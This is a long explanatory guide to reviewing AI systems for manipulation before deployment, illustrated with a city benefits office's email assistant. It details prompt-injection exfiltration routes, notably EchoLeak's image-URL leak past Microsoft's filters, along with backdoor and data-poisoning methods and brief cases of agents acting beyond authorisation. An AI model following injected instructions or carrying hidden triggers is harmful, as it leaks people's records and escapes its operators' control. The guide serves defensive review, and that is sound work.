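# Security Review of AI Systems Before Deployment: Testing for Manipulation and Attack, and Deciding on Approval

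## What a security review of an AI system examines

A security review examines, before deployment, whether anyone can manipulate or attack an AI system and what the consequences would be. Reviewers look for ways to make the system make mistakes, follow an outsider's instructions, reveal confidential information or stop working. They report their findings to whoever can allow, restrict or refuse deployment. Much of the work resembles security testing of ordinary software, but systems that learn from data also have weaknesses that ordinary programs lack, and finding them requires other methods.

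Suppose a city benefits office wants an assistant to handle its inbox. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It would read incoming email and attachments, look up case records and send replies. Most messages would be routine, such as a claimant asking when a payment will arrive or attaching a payslip. But anyone can write to the address, and the assistant would read every message with access to all claimants' files. Before deciding whether to approve the launch, the office's director needs to know whether a stranger could, just by sending email, get the assistant to disclose someone's record, send a claimant false information or stop working. If some risk remains after every reasonable precaution, she also has to decide whether it is acceptable to the office.

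Four parties are involved in review and approval. The developer is whoever creates or adapts the model or the system, and the operator is the organisation that puts the system into use. Both terms follow ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard under which one organisation can hold both roles. (The EU's AI Act calls the operator a "deployer" and uses "operator" for a wider group that includes importers and distributors.) In the example, the company that trained the language model and the contractor that connected it to the mailbox and the case database are both developers, and the city office is the operator. The reviewer examines the system and reports the findings; ETSI recommends independent testers whose skills fit the system. The approver, here the director, decides whether to approve it. It helps to keep the reviewer and approver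 separate because a reviewer can establish that an attack works and how often, but technical findings can't settle how much risk claimants should bear for quicker replies.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A security review, in the sense used here, examines whether an outsider can attack an AI system. People often confuse this with whether somebody can use the system to attack others, for instance to write malicious software or break into a network. The answers to the two questions can differ. A small program that sorts scanned forms is no help in attacking others, but a doctored scan may fool it. A very capable model behind strict access controls may be hard to attack and still be dangerous if a paying customer misuses it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction in its draft Cyber AI Profile, which treats securing AI systems, defending networks with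 AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work.

The questions overlap in places. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks on AI, includes a category called misuse enablement, in which attackers get around the owner's restrictions on a model's output, usually to obtain harmful material. A prompt written to do this is called a jailbreak. The attacker defeats the system's protections, but the eventual victims are other people. A security reviewer can test whether the restrictions hold, but assessing how much harm the model could do without them requires a different kind of evaluation.

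An attacker can also use a hijacked system to harm other people. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that causes a model built into a mail program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list once the model reads it. At the benefits office, the recipients would be claimants, who have good reason to trust a message from the city's address. The review should therefore cover any harm to third parties that results from an attack on the system.

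### The families of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by, among other things, what the attacker wants and when the attacker acts. An attacker may want to make the system produce the attacker's preferred result instead of the right one (integrity), reveal protected information (privacy) or become unusable for other people (availability). For systems that generate content, misuse is an additional goal. The attack may happen while the model learns from data (training) or while it handles real inputs (deployment). Reviewers can try deployment attacks on the finished system, but an attack during training may have succeeded long before the operator first saw the model.

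Poisoning happens at the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. For example, a spammer who slips mislabelled messages into a spam filter's training data can teach the filter to let his mail through. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself and offer the altered version for others to build on. Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An assistant with a backdoor might answer correctly for months and misbehave only when an email contains a certain phrase. The operator cannot count on removing a backdoor by adapting the model, because Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (further training for a specific job) and additional safety training.

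An evasion attack alters a model's input, rather than the model itself, so that the model misclassifies it or otherwise errs. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several US state workforce agencies relied on. People wore masks, or presented deepfakes or pictures and videos of someone else, to claim unemployment benefits. These attacks can be simple. Vassilev and colleagues also report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake sites that harvest passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. Academic research concentrates on mathematically optimised changes, so a reviewer who tried only those would have missed the methods used in both cases.

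Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the system's user and types the text in, and indirect when the text is in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the main concern for the benefits office, because an attached letter could contain wording, perhaps invisible to a human reader, meant to make the assistant add another claimant's details to its reply. Unlike direct injection, it often harms the legitimate user. Attackers can use prompt injection for different goals, including falsifying answers, extracting records or blocking the service.

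Confidentiality attacks target training data, private records, hidden instructions or the model itself. (Vassilev and colleagues classify them as "privacy" attacks, and note that traditional cybersecurity prefers "confidentiality".) A predictive model, which assigns labels or scores, can leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker who queries a model that scores benefit claims for fraud may be able to infer whether a given person's file was in the training data, and so learn that the person once claimed benefits. Language models can do so more directly, because a plain request is sometimes enough to bring out passages from a document that the model was only supposed to summarise.

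Attacks on availability slow the system down or stop it. Some inputs take far more computing time than others, and an attacker who can only send queries can exploit the difference. With a language model, injected text may also make the model do a long, pointless task before answering, or treat one of its tools as forbidden. A batch of attachments containing such text could hold up the benefits inbox even while every server works normally.

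### Why an ordinary software review is not enough

An AI system still needs an ordinary software review. If the case database accepts a default password, an attacker can get in without manipulating the language model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft European standard published by CEN-CENELEC in May 2026, likewise covers only what is specific to AI and leaves the conventional requirements for servers, networks and software in force. Somebody therefore has to do both reviews. The conventional review is not enough on its own because it relies on assumptions about software that do not hold for a language model.

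Reviewers of conventional software can assume that instructions and data are distinct and that a good design keeps them separate. SQL injection is an attack that exploits a failure to separate them. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. In a badly written website, whatever a visitor types into a form becomes part of such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database return its contents. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database never executes the input.

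A language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues call this "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre within NIST, also presents it as the latest form of a very old problem. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that security staff who think of prompt injection as another SQL injection will expect the same kind of fix, and that none exists. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that is already there. A language model has no such distinction, because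 it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, marking untrusted passages or scanning for suspicious ones may all make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't change how the model works. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

The accounts all trace the problem to the mixing of instructions and data, so they conflict less than they seem to. David C's objection concerns the remedy. It is a cautious forecast based on how present models work, not a proof. Vassilev and colleagues lend it some support, noting that common machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proofs available in cryptography and that developers mostly adopt safeguards because they appear to work. The forecast would not apply to a future design that truly separated instructions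 from data.

The claim also covers only the model, not the whole system around it. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that somebody with fewer rights can talk into acting for them, and using ordinary software to enforce limits on what it can do, however a request is worded. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. At the benefits office, a model processing a claimant's email could then open only that claimant's record, and a model processing an email from an unknown sender could open no records. The office would need a reliable way to identify the sender, and it could not leave that to the model. David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining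 risk.

A language model can also give different results for the same input, which conventional testers do not expect. An attack that fails once may therefore work later without any change to the system. In early CAISI experiments with a model released in October 2024, average success over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. That model is long out of date, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's odds. An attacker can send 25 emails for free, and if each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 72%.

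Flaws in a language model are also harder to repair than conventional bugs. A programmer can usually correct the faulty lines of a conventional program and run a test that confirms the fix. A language model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values that nobody wrote by hand. Further training may suppress one form of an attack but not paraphrases of it. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases for the same reason, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. The operator often cannot alter the model and has to wait for the developer. ETSI requires developers to plan for cases where no update is possible, and cautions that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. The approver must either knowingly accept this remaining risk or refuse it.

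### The order of work

Reviewers first map every route by which an outsider's text, files or data can reach the system, and everything the system can read or do in response. They then inspect the model, data and software components that the operator obtained from others, since these may have been poisoned before the operator received them. Next, they test the system with manipulated inputs and try to extract information from it or overload it. Because some attacks will probably get past the model, they also check the surrounding safeguards that prevent attacks, detect them or limit their harm. The system's output varies, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. Reviewers therefore repeat their attacks and measure how often each succeeds.

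The CEN-CENELEC draft follows much the same sequence: circumstances of use, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, protective measures, tests and acceptance criteria. It puts the measures before the tests, which suits a developer who is still building the system, but a reviewer shortly before launch finds most of the measures already in place. Acceptance criteria are the conditions that the results must meet for approval. The office should write them down before testing starts, or it will be strongly tempted to fit them to the results. No general standard can supply the numbers. Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the application.

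Using the results and the criteria, the director can approve the assistant, refuse it, or approve a reduced version, perhaps one that drafts replies for a clerk to send. Her decision applies only to the system the reviewers examined. She has to reopen the decision if the developer replaces the model, the office connects the assistant to the payment system, or somebody publishes a new kind of attack.

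## Mapping what an attacker could reach

A review begins with threat modelling, which means mapping what an attacker could reach and do. Reviewers list attack paths, each starting at something an outsider controls and ending in harm, and choose their tests from that list. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide to AI adoption that draws on more than 1,200 resources, places mapping and assessment before the stages at which an organisation acquires or develops a system. If the benefits office finds a dangerous permission before it signs the contract, it can leave the permission out, whereas removing it a month before launch may mean rebuilding the assistant.

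### From assets to attack paths

Reviewers start by listing the assets, meaning anything whose loss or misuse would do harm. At the benefits office, these include the case records, the model, the hidden instructions the contractor wrote for it, the passwords and access tokens the assistant uses to log in to the mailbox and the database, and the city's trusted email address. It helps to note which losses the office could reverse, such as a stalled inbox, and which nobody could, such as a stranger reading a case record.

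The reviewers then list every channel through which outsiders' content enters. These include emails and attachments, along with their subject lines and file names. The case database is easier to overlook, but it holds letters that claimants sent earlier as well as private data. A passage planted in a letter in March could affect the assistant in June, when it opens the file to answer an unrelated question. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, includes this kind of lasting influence among the classes of attack to test. AI agents are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools.

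The reviewers should list what the assistant can read, change or send by checking the actual settings of its accounts, since a description of its job may leave things out. Suppose the contractor saved time by reusing a database account that can edit records as well as read them. The assistant never needs to edit a record, but an attacker who hijacked it could use it to change a claimant's bank details. Excess permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a software subscription is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

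The reviewers use these lists to trace the paths an attack could take. For each channel, they ask which permissions the model could use after reading something hostile there, and what harm would follow. On every path, they look for a point where something other than the model controls whether the action goes ahead, such as a database that refuses the request or a clerk who has to approve it. OpenAI suggests noting the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before it reaches such a point. At the benefits office, this might be a reply containing someone else's full case file.

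An approval step may cover less than it seems to. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts answers for a person to approve. Approval limits what the agent can send in those answers, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may leak by another route. OpenAI, which sells agents, offers this as practical advice and gives no measurements to support it. However, a well-documented attack on a competitor's product shows how such a leak can happen.

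### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal an organisation's data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from Aim's disclosure.

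The attacker's email contained instructions written to look like ordinary business text, and Microsoft's detector for injected prompts missed them. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for relevant material. It retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, the model put confidential details into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognise the link's format. The employee's program then automatically tried to load the image, sending a request that contained the confidential details. Another safeguard allowed such requests only to approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request, and it passed the details to the attacker's server.

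Most of the components were working as intended. Copilot is supposed to search mail, office programs are supposed to display images, and the Microsoft service existed to fetch web page previews. A reviewer who examined only the image display might have found nothing worth reporting, because the danger came from combining it with a stranger's email and confidential files. OpenAI advises starting a threat model with separate components, which are easier to analyse than a whole system. That is a sensible start, but reviewers still have to follow each path across all the components.

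Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the disclosure on 11 June, and told customers that they needed to do nothing. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection could be used to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, where an email caused the assistant to gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

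According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Because published scores can differ this much, an office can't set its own priorities by copying one. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that also came to light in 2025. ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might have shown nothing. Reviewers therefore need to record where each outgoing request originates, because a filter on the city's network cannot stop requests from a supplier's server.

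### Why reviewers examine the whole system

A language model with no tools and no access to records can give a user a bad answer, but it can't forward a case file. If the office connects the same model to a mailbox and a database, the same manipulation can do far more damage. The surrounding software may also make the model easier to manipulate.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of malicious requests to chatbots and to web-browsing agents built on the same safety-trained models. The chatbots complied with none of the requests, while the agents complied with 46.6%. By adding and removing components of the agent, the researchers found that compliance rose when the software placed the user's goal among the developer's instructions, when the model produced its actions one step at a time, and when it received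 a running record of its earlier actions and what it had seen.

The experiment is from February 2025, and the malicious requests came from the user, so the figures do not predict how often a hidden instruction in an email would succeed today. They do show that a model that does well when tested on its own can do worse once a developer builds it into an agent. The reviewers at the benefits office should therefore test the assistant with the instructions, tools and permissions it will have after launch. Chiang and colleagues also warn that mock websites may make an agent more willing to carry out harmful actions than real ones would. An obviously fake inbox might have a similar effect.

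### Assumptions about the attacker

A path matters only if somebody could follow it, so the reviewers record what they assume about the attacker's skill, access to the system, knowledge of it and number of attempts. Without this record, a finding that no attack succeeded means little, because a reader cannot tell which attackers the testers had in mind.

For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral assume that the attacker can email an employee but cannot query Copilot and has no inside help. They also assume that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally and that the malicious email gets past the spam filter. Someone attacking the benefits office's assistant would have better access. Because the assistant replies to whoever writes in, the attacker can see how it responded to one email before writing the next. Some attackers will also be claimants with real cases, so there is good reason for the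 assistant to answer them in detail.

It's safer to overestimate what an attacker knows about the system than to underestimate it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, points out that details of a model can become known through public documents or routine use. For example, a city may have to publish its contract with the supplier, which could name the model. The office should not rely on the system's design staying secret.

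A defence that stops almost every attack in one test can fail when attackers are more skilled or have more attempts. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original tests of most of these defences had found that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers let attackers keep adjusting their attempts, attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, and human participants in a prize competition beat all of them. One automated method used 32 sessions of five rounds each, a total of 160 exchanges, which is equivalent to about five emails a day for a month.

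For the benefits office, the reviewers might assume the attacker is an outsider who knows the system's general design, writes from many addresses, sees the replies and can hire a specialist. They might leave out anyone with administrator access to the city's servers, provided the ordinary software review covers that threat. The approver should see such exclusions before she decides.

### Two rules for spotting dangerous combinations

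The number of possible paths grows quickly as a system gains tools. Two simple rules help reviewers find the worst ones before they have traced everything. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed one of them in June 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can steal data from a system that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. Willison lists demonstrations against commercial products going back to April 2023. He notes that vendors usually responded by closing the route by which data left, which suggests that they found this easier than stopping the model from following the attacker's instructions.

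The benefits assistant has all three ingredients, and its ordinary replies go to the person who may be attacking it. In other systems, the route by which data can leave is harder to see. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a reviewer who only looked for a "send" function would have concluded that the third ingredient was missing. Willison counts any web request as such a route, including one that loads an image, and even a link that a user might click.

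The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who gets an agent to delete files or alter records does not need to send anything out. In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the idea. Its three properties are:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

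Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session under the rule. A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Meta's example is an email assistant much like the one at the benefits office. It becomes safer if it reads email only from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or sends nothing to a stranger without a person's approval. A public office cannot restrict itself to trusted senders, but it could have the assistant answer general questions about deadlines and forms without access to case records, or have a clerk approve each reply. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change during a session, provided the change breaks the path. For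 example, an agent could read web pages and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems.

Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes as well as theft, but he soon updated his post *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of [A] and [C] as safe, and he pointed out that it can do harm without any private data. If the benefits assistant had no access to case records, an attacker might still get it to send claimants false payment advice from the city's address. Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not replace the principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the permissions it needs. Reviewers can treat a combination of all three properties as a reason to require a safeguard or a different design, but they should still run the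 tests when one property is absent.

### Checking the map against known attacks

Reviewers who rely on their own imagination will overlook attacks that others have already documented. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. It sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). For example, the path from a stranger's email to a leaked record might use prompt injection for initial access, retrieval from an information repository for collection, and data leakage through the language model for exfiltration (removing the data). Reviewers can use these shared terms to look up documented cases at each step and compare their findings with those of other organisations.

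ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 version. EC-Council, a training organisation, later counted 16 tactics and 170 techniques, a figure that probably includes the sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence behind each one. The label "feasible", for instance, marks a technique that has worked in a research setting. The filter helps an office with a small budget decide what to test first. But an attack that nobody has yet used against a real victim may still work, so a low maturity rating is a poor reason to dismiss an attack path that closely fits the system.

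ATLAS can also show where a single safeguard would help most. MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If several attack paths through the office's system depend on the same step, such as an unrestricted search of the case database, blocking that step interrupts them all.

CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* points out that ATLAS describes what attackers do but does not prescribe which controls to buy. The SAFE-AI report partly connects attacks to controls. Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into its environment (servers and networks), its AI platform (the software), the model and the data. For each threat, they list the relevant controls for these parts from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. They identify 100 controls that AI may affect and provide questions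 for assessors to ask the system's owners.

To limit the disclosure of sensitive information, the report recommends restricting the flow of information and applying least privilege in all four parts of the system. The likely remaining risk, according to the report, is that assessors may miss some routes by which a complex system could disclose information, so the organisation will also need continuous monitoring. An assessor at the benefits office could use these entries to ask which accounts can search the case database, who enforces the limits, and what would reveal a leak.

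SAFE-AI dates from April 2025 and uses an older ATLAS matrix with 14 tactics, so it omits many of the newer techniques aimed at agents. Reviewers have to add those themselves. At that time, NIST had not yet published an adaptation of its catalogue for AI systems. It has since begun one, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* has separate categories for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The benefits assistant would fall mainly under single agents.

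### The map for the benefits office

The reviewers can now put the main paths into a table. They assume that the assistant replies without a clerk's approval, except where the table mentions a draft, and that it still uses the database account that can edit records.

| Entry point | Permission | Possible harm | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email from a stranger | Search all case records and reply | The reply discloses another claimant's record | Ask for an invented claimant's details through hidden instructions and check all outgoing messages |
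| Attachment with hidden text | Send email to any address | A claimant receives false advice from the city | Check whether the attachment can change the recipient or the content |
| Email from a claimant | Edit case records | An attacker changes someone's bank details | Try to edit an invented record, then repeat after removing the permission |
| Old letter in a case file | Read the file during a later enquiry | Planted instructions take effect weeks afterwards | Plant text in an invented file and send a routine question about the case |
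| Email that leads to a draft for a clerk | Include links and images in the draft | Data leaves when the clerk opens the draft | Open the draft in the clerk's usual program and record all outgoing requests |
| Many emails or very demanding attachments | Use computing time without a fixed limit | Other claimants wait for answers | Measure delays to ordinary messages under load |
| Update to the model or connecting software | Run with the assistant's permissions | A hidden change alters its behaviour | Check the update's origin and contents, then repeat the other tests |

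The row about the draft applies EchoLeak to the clerk's approval of replies, a safeguard the office might otherwise trust. If the clerk's program loads images automatically, a confidential record could leak before the clerk decides whether to approve the reply. The row about editing records covers a permission the assistant doesn't need, so the office should remove it whether or not the test attack succeeds.

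To turn a row into an attack scenario, the reviewers add a rule for judging success. For a leaked record, they might count an attempt as a success if any detail of the invented claimant appears in a message or web request that leaves the system. They should write this rule down before the test. Otherwise, people could disagree about whether a partial leak counts, such as a surname without the case number.

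Only the attack in the row about updates needs nothing in the inbox or the case files. The reviewers check what came from suppliers before sending test emails.

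## Checking models, data and components

The benefits office's assistant combines work from several suppliers. One company trained the language model, the contractor may have trained it further on sample letters, and the connecting software uses packages by programmers neither of them knows. Any of these suppliers, or an intruder who reached their files, could have planted something that the office's test emails would almost never trigger. The reviewers therefore have to examine the parts themselves or, where they can't, the evidence about them.

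### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data. They add texts that contain a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, followed by the behaviour they want. Training adjusts the model's numerical values, or weights, until it tends to continue text as its examples do, so it learns to respond to the trigger with that behaviour. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker can include the same texts without the trigger and with normal answers.

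For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. They trained some models to comply with harmful requests that had "pls" attached and to refuse the same requests without it. Without the refusal examples, the models might have started complying with everything, which any tester would notice.

Suppose the reviewers send 10,000 ordinary emails and the assistant handles them all properly. If the emails are typical, the reviewers can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 messages of that kind. But they still don't know what the assistant will do when someone who knows the trigger uses it. Guessing the trigger isn't practical. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, or pieces of text (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). That allows over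 a billion pairs, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 30 years.

Standard performance tests don't help much in detecting backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, the average scores of backdoored models on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models. Some backdoors changed scores on the one benchmark that measures truthfulness by up to 10%, but a reviewer would need a clean copy of the same model to notice.

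The trigger may also be a topic rather than a strange phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond negatively whenever a prompt concerned one famous person. A similar backdoor might make the benefits office's model give wrong deadlines to anyone who mentions a particular housing estate. Testers would find it only if they mentioned that estate in their tests and checked the deadlines.

### The 250-document experiment

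In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which about 420,000 tokens from an attacker were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which made large models look like difficult targets. At the 0.1% share used in one earlier study, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

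In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They repeated every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

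Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how random the continuations were. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

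This result leaves open whether anyone could plant a harmful backdoor in a leading commercial model with 250 web pages. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or drop their safeguards, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. Commercial developers also give models extensive further training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive it. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main practical obstacle.

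The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the benefits office's situation, and they used a harmful backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and for the Llama model this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Both models are now old, but the contractor would be doing a similar kind of fine-tuning, perhaps with a few thousand past letters and replies.

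The attacker in the experiment controlled both the request and the answer. A claimant could hide a phrase in one of those letters but doesn't write the clerk's reply. The reviewers should therefore ask who could have changed the replies, including staff at any outside firm that prepared the data.

### Searching a model for backdoors

If the office can obtain the model's weights, the reviewers can look for a backdoor directly. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on this from 2020 through its TrojAI programme. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main methods. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast, but it works poorly on large models because the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger takes far more computing, but was arguably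 the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues regard detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to extract them. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and records the output under 510 different settings. It then collects recurring phrases and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary questions. When a piece contains the trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the question, and the answers become less varied and differ from the usual ones. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and checks whether any of the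 top ten changes the model's behaviour. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one can be enough to set off a backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them itself. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result.

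Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and the team has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. Its final step needs a measure of changed behaviour. The team had one measure for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, so an office worried about leaked case records would have to devise its own.

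In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different backdoor, which responded to prompts that showed an obsession with a fictional world. Only one of the 512 passages they sampled from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and short passages, so this was not a full trial of the scanner. Still, it suggests that a model may not reveal a trigger that is a theme or tone as readily as one that is a fixed phrase.

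Hughes and colleagues tried the simpler method of testing candidates one by one. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each candidate produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. A real reviewer would have had less success, because nobody would have put the trigger on the list. Many other strings scored well because they worked as ordinary jailbreaks, and in one model 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour. They conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor.

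If the contractor fine-tuned a well-known open model, the reviewers can examine how fine-tuning changed its weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a comparison with clean fine-tuned models flagged every backdoor tested, across three model families. It also flagged two of six clean models at first, only because the researchers had trained them with smaller adjustments at each step. A correction removed these false alarms, but the threshold for one of the families is based on a single clean model. To use this method, an office would need its own clean models for comparison, trained in much the same way as the contractor's.

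Some tools check messages for triggers as they arrive. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes such a tool for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. In tests on 12,475 messages with a trigger and as many without, the tool rejected 98.5% of the triggered messages and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 34 emails a day in an office that receives 1,000 clean ones.

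A scan is worth running if the benefits office has the model's weights. If the scan finds a trigger that works, that is a good reason to refuse the model, even though it doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit those too. Repairing the model is a poor alternative, because nobody can yet be certain that a repair removed the whole backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, because the tools have known blind spots that attackers can read about in published research.

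### Origin records, hashes and signatures

Because scans miss things, the reviewers also need to know where each part came from and whether anyone has altered it since. ETSI's standard covers both. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they use it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. The record alone won't reveal poisoned data, but ETSI notes that people usually discover such data after training, if at all. If someone reports that a website carried poisoned pages in a certain week, a developer with good records can check whether it collected those pages.

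The standard also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The contractor can calculate the hash of the model it downloaded and compare it with the developer's. If the two match, the file has not changed since the developer calculated the hash.

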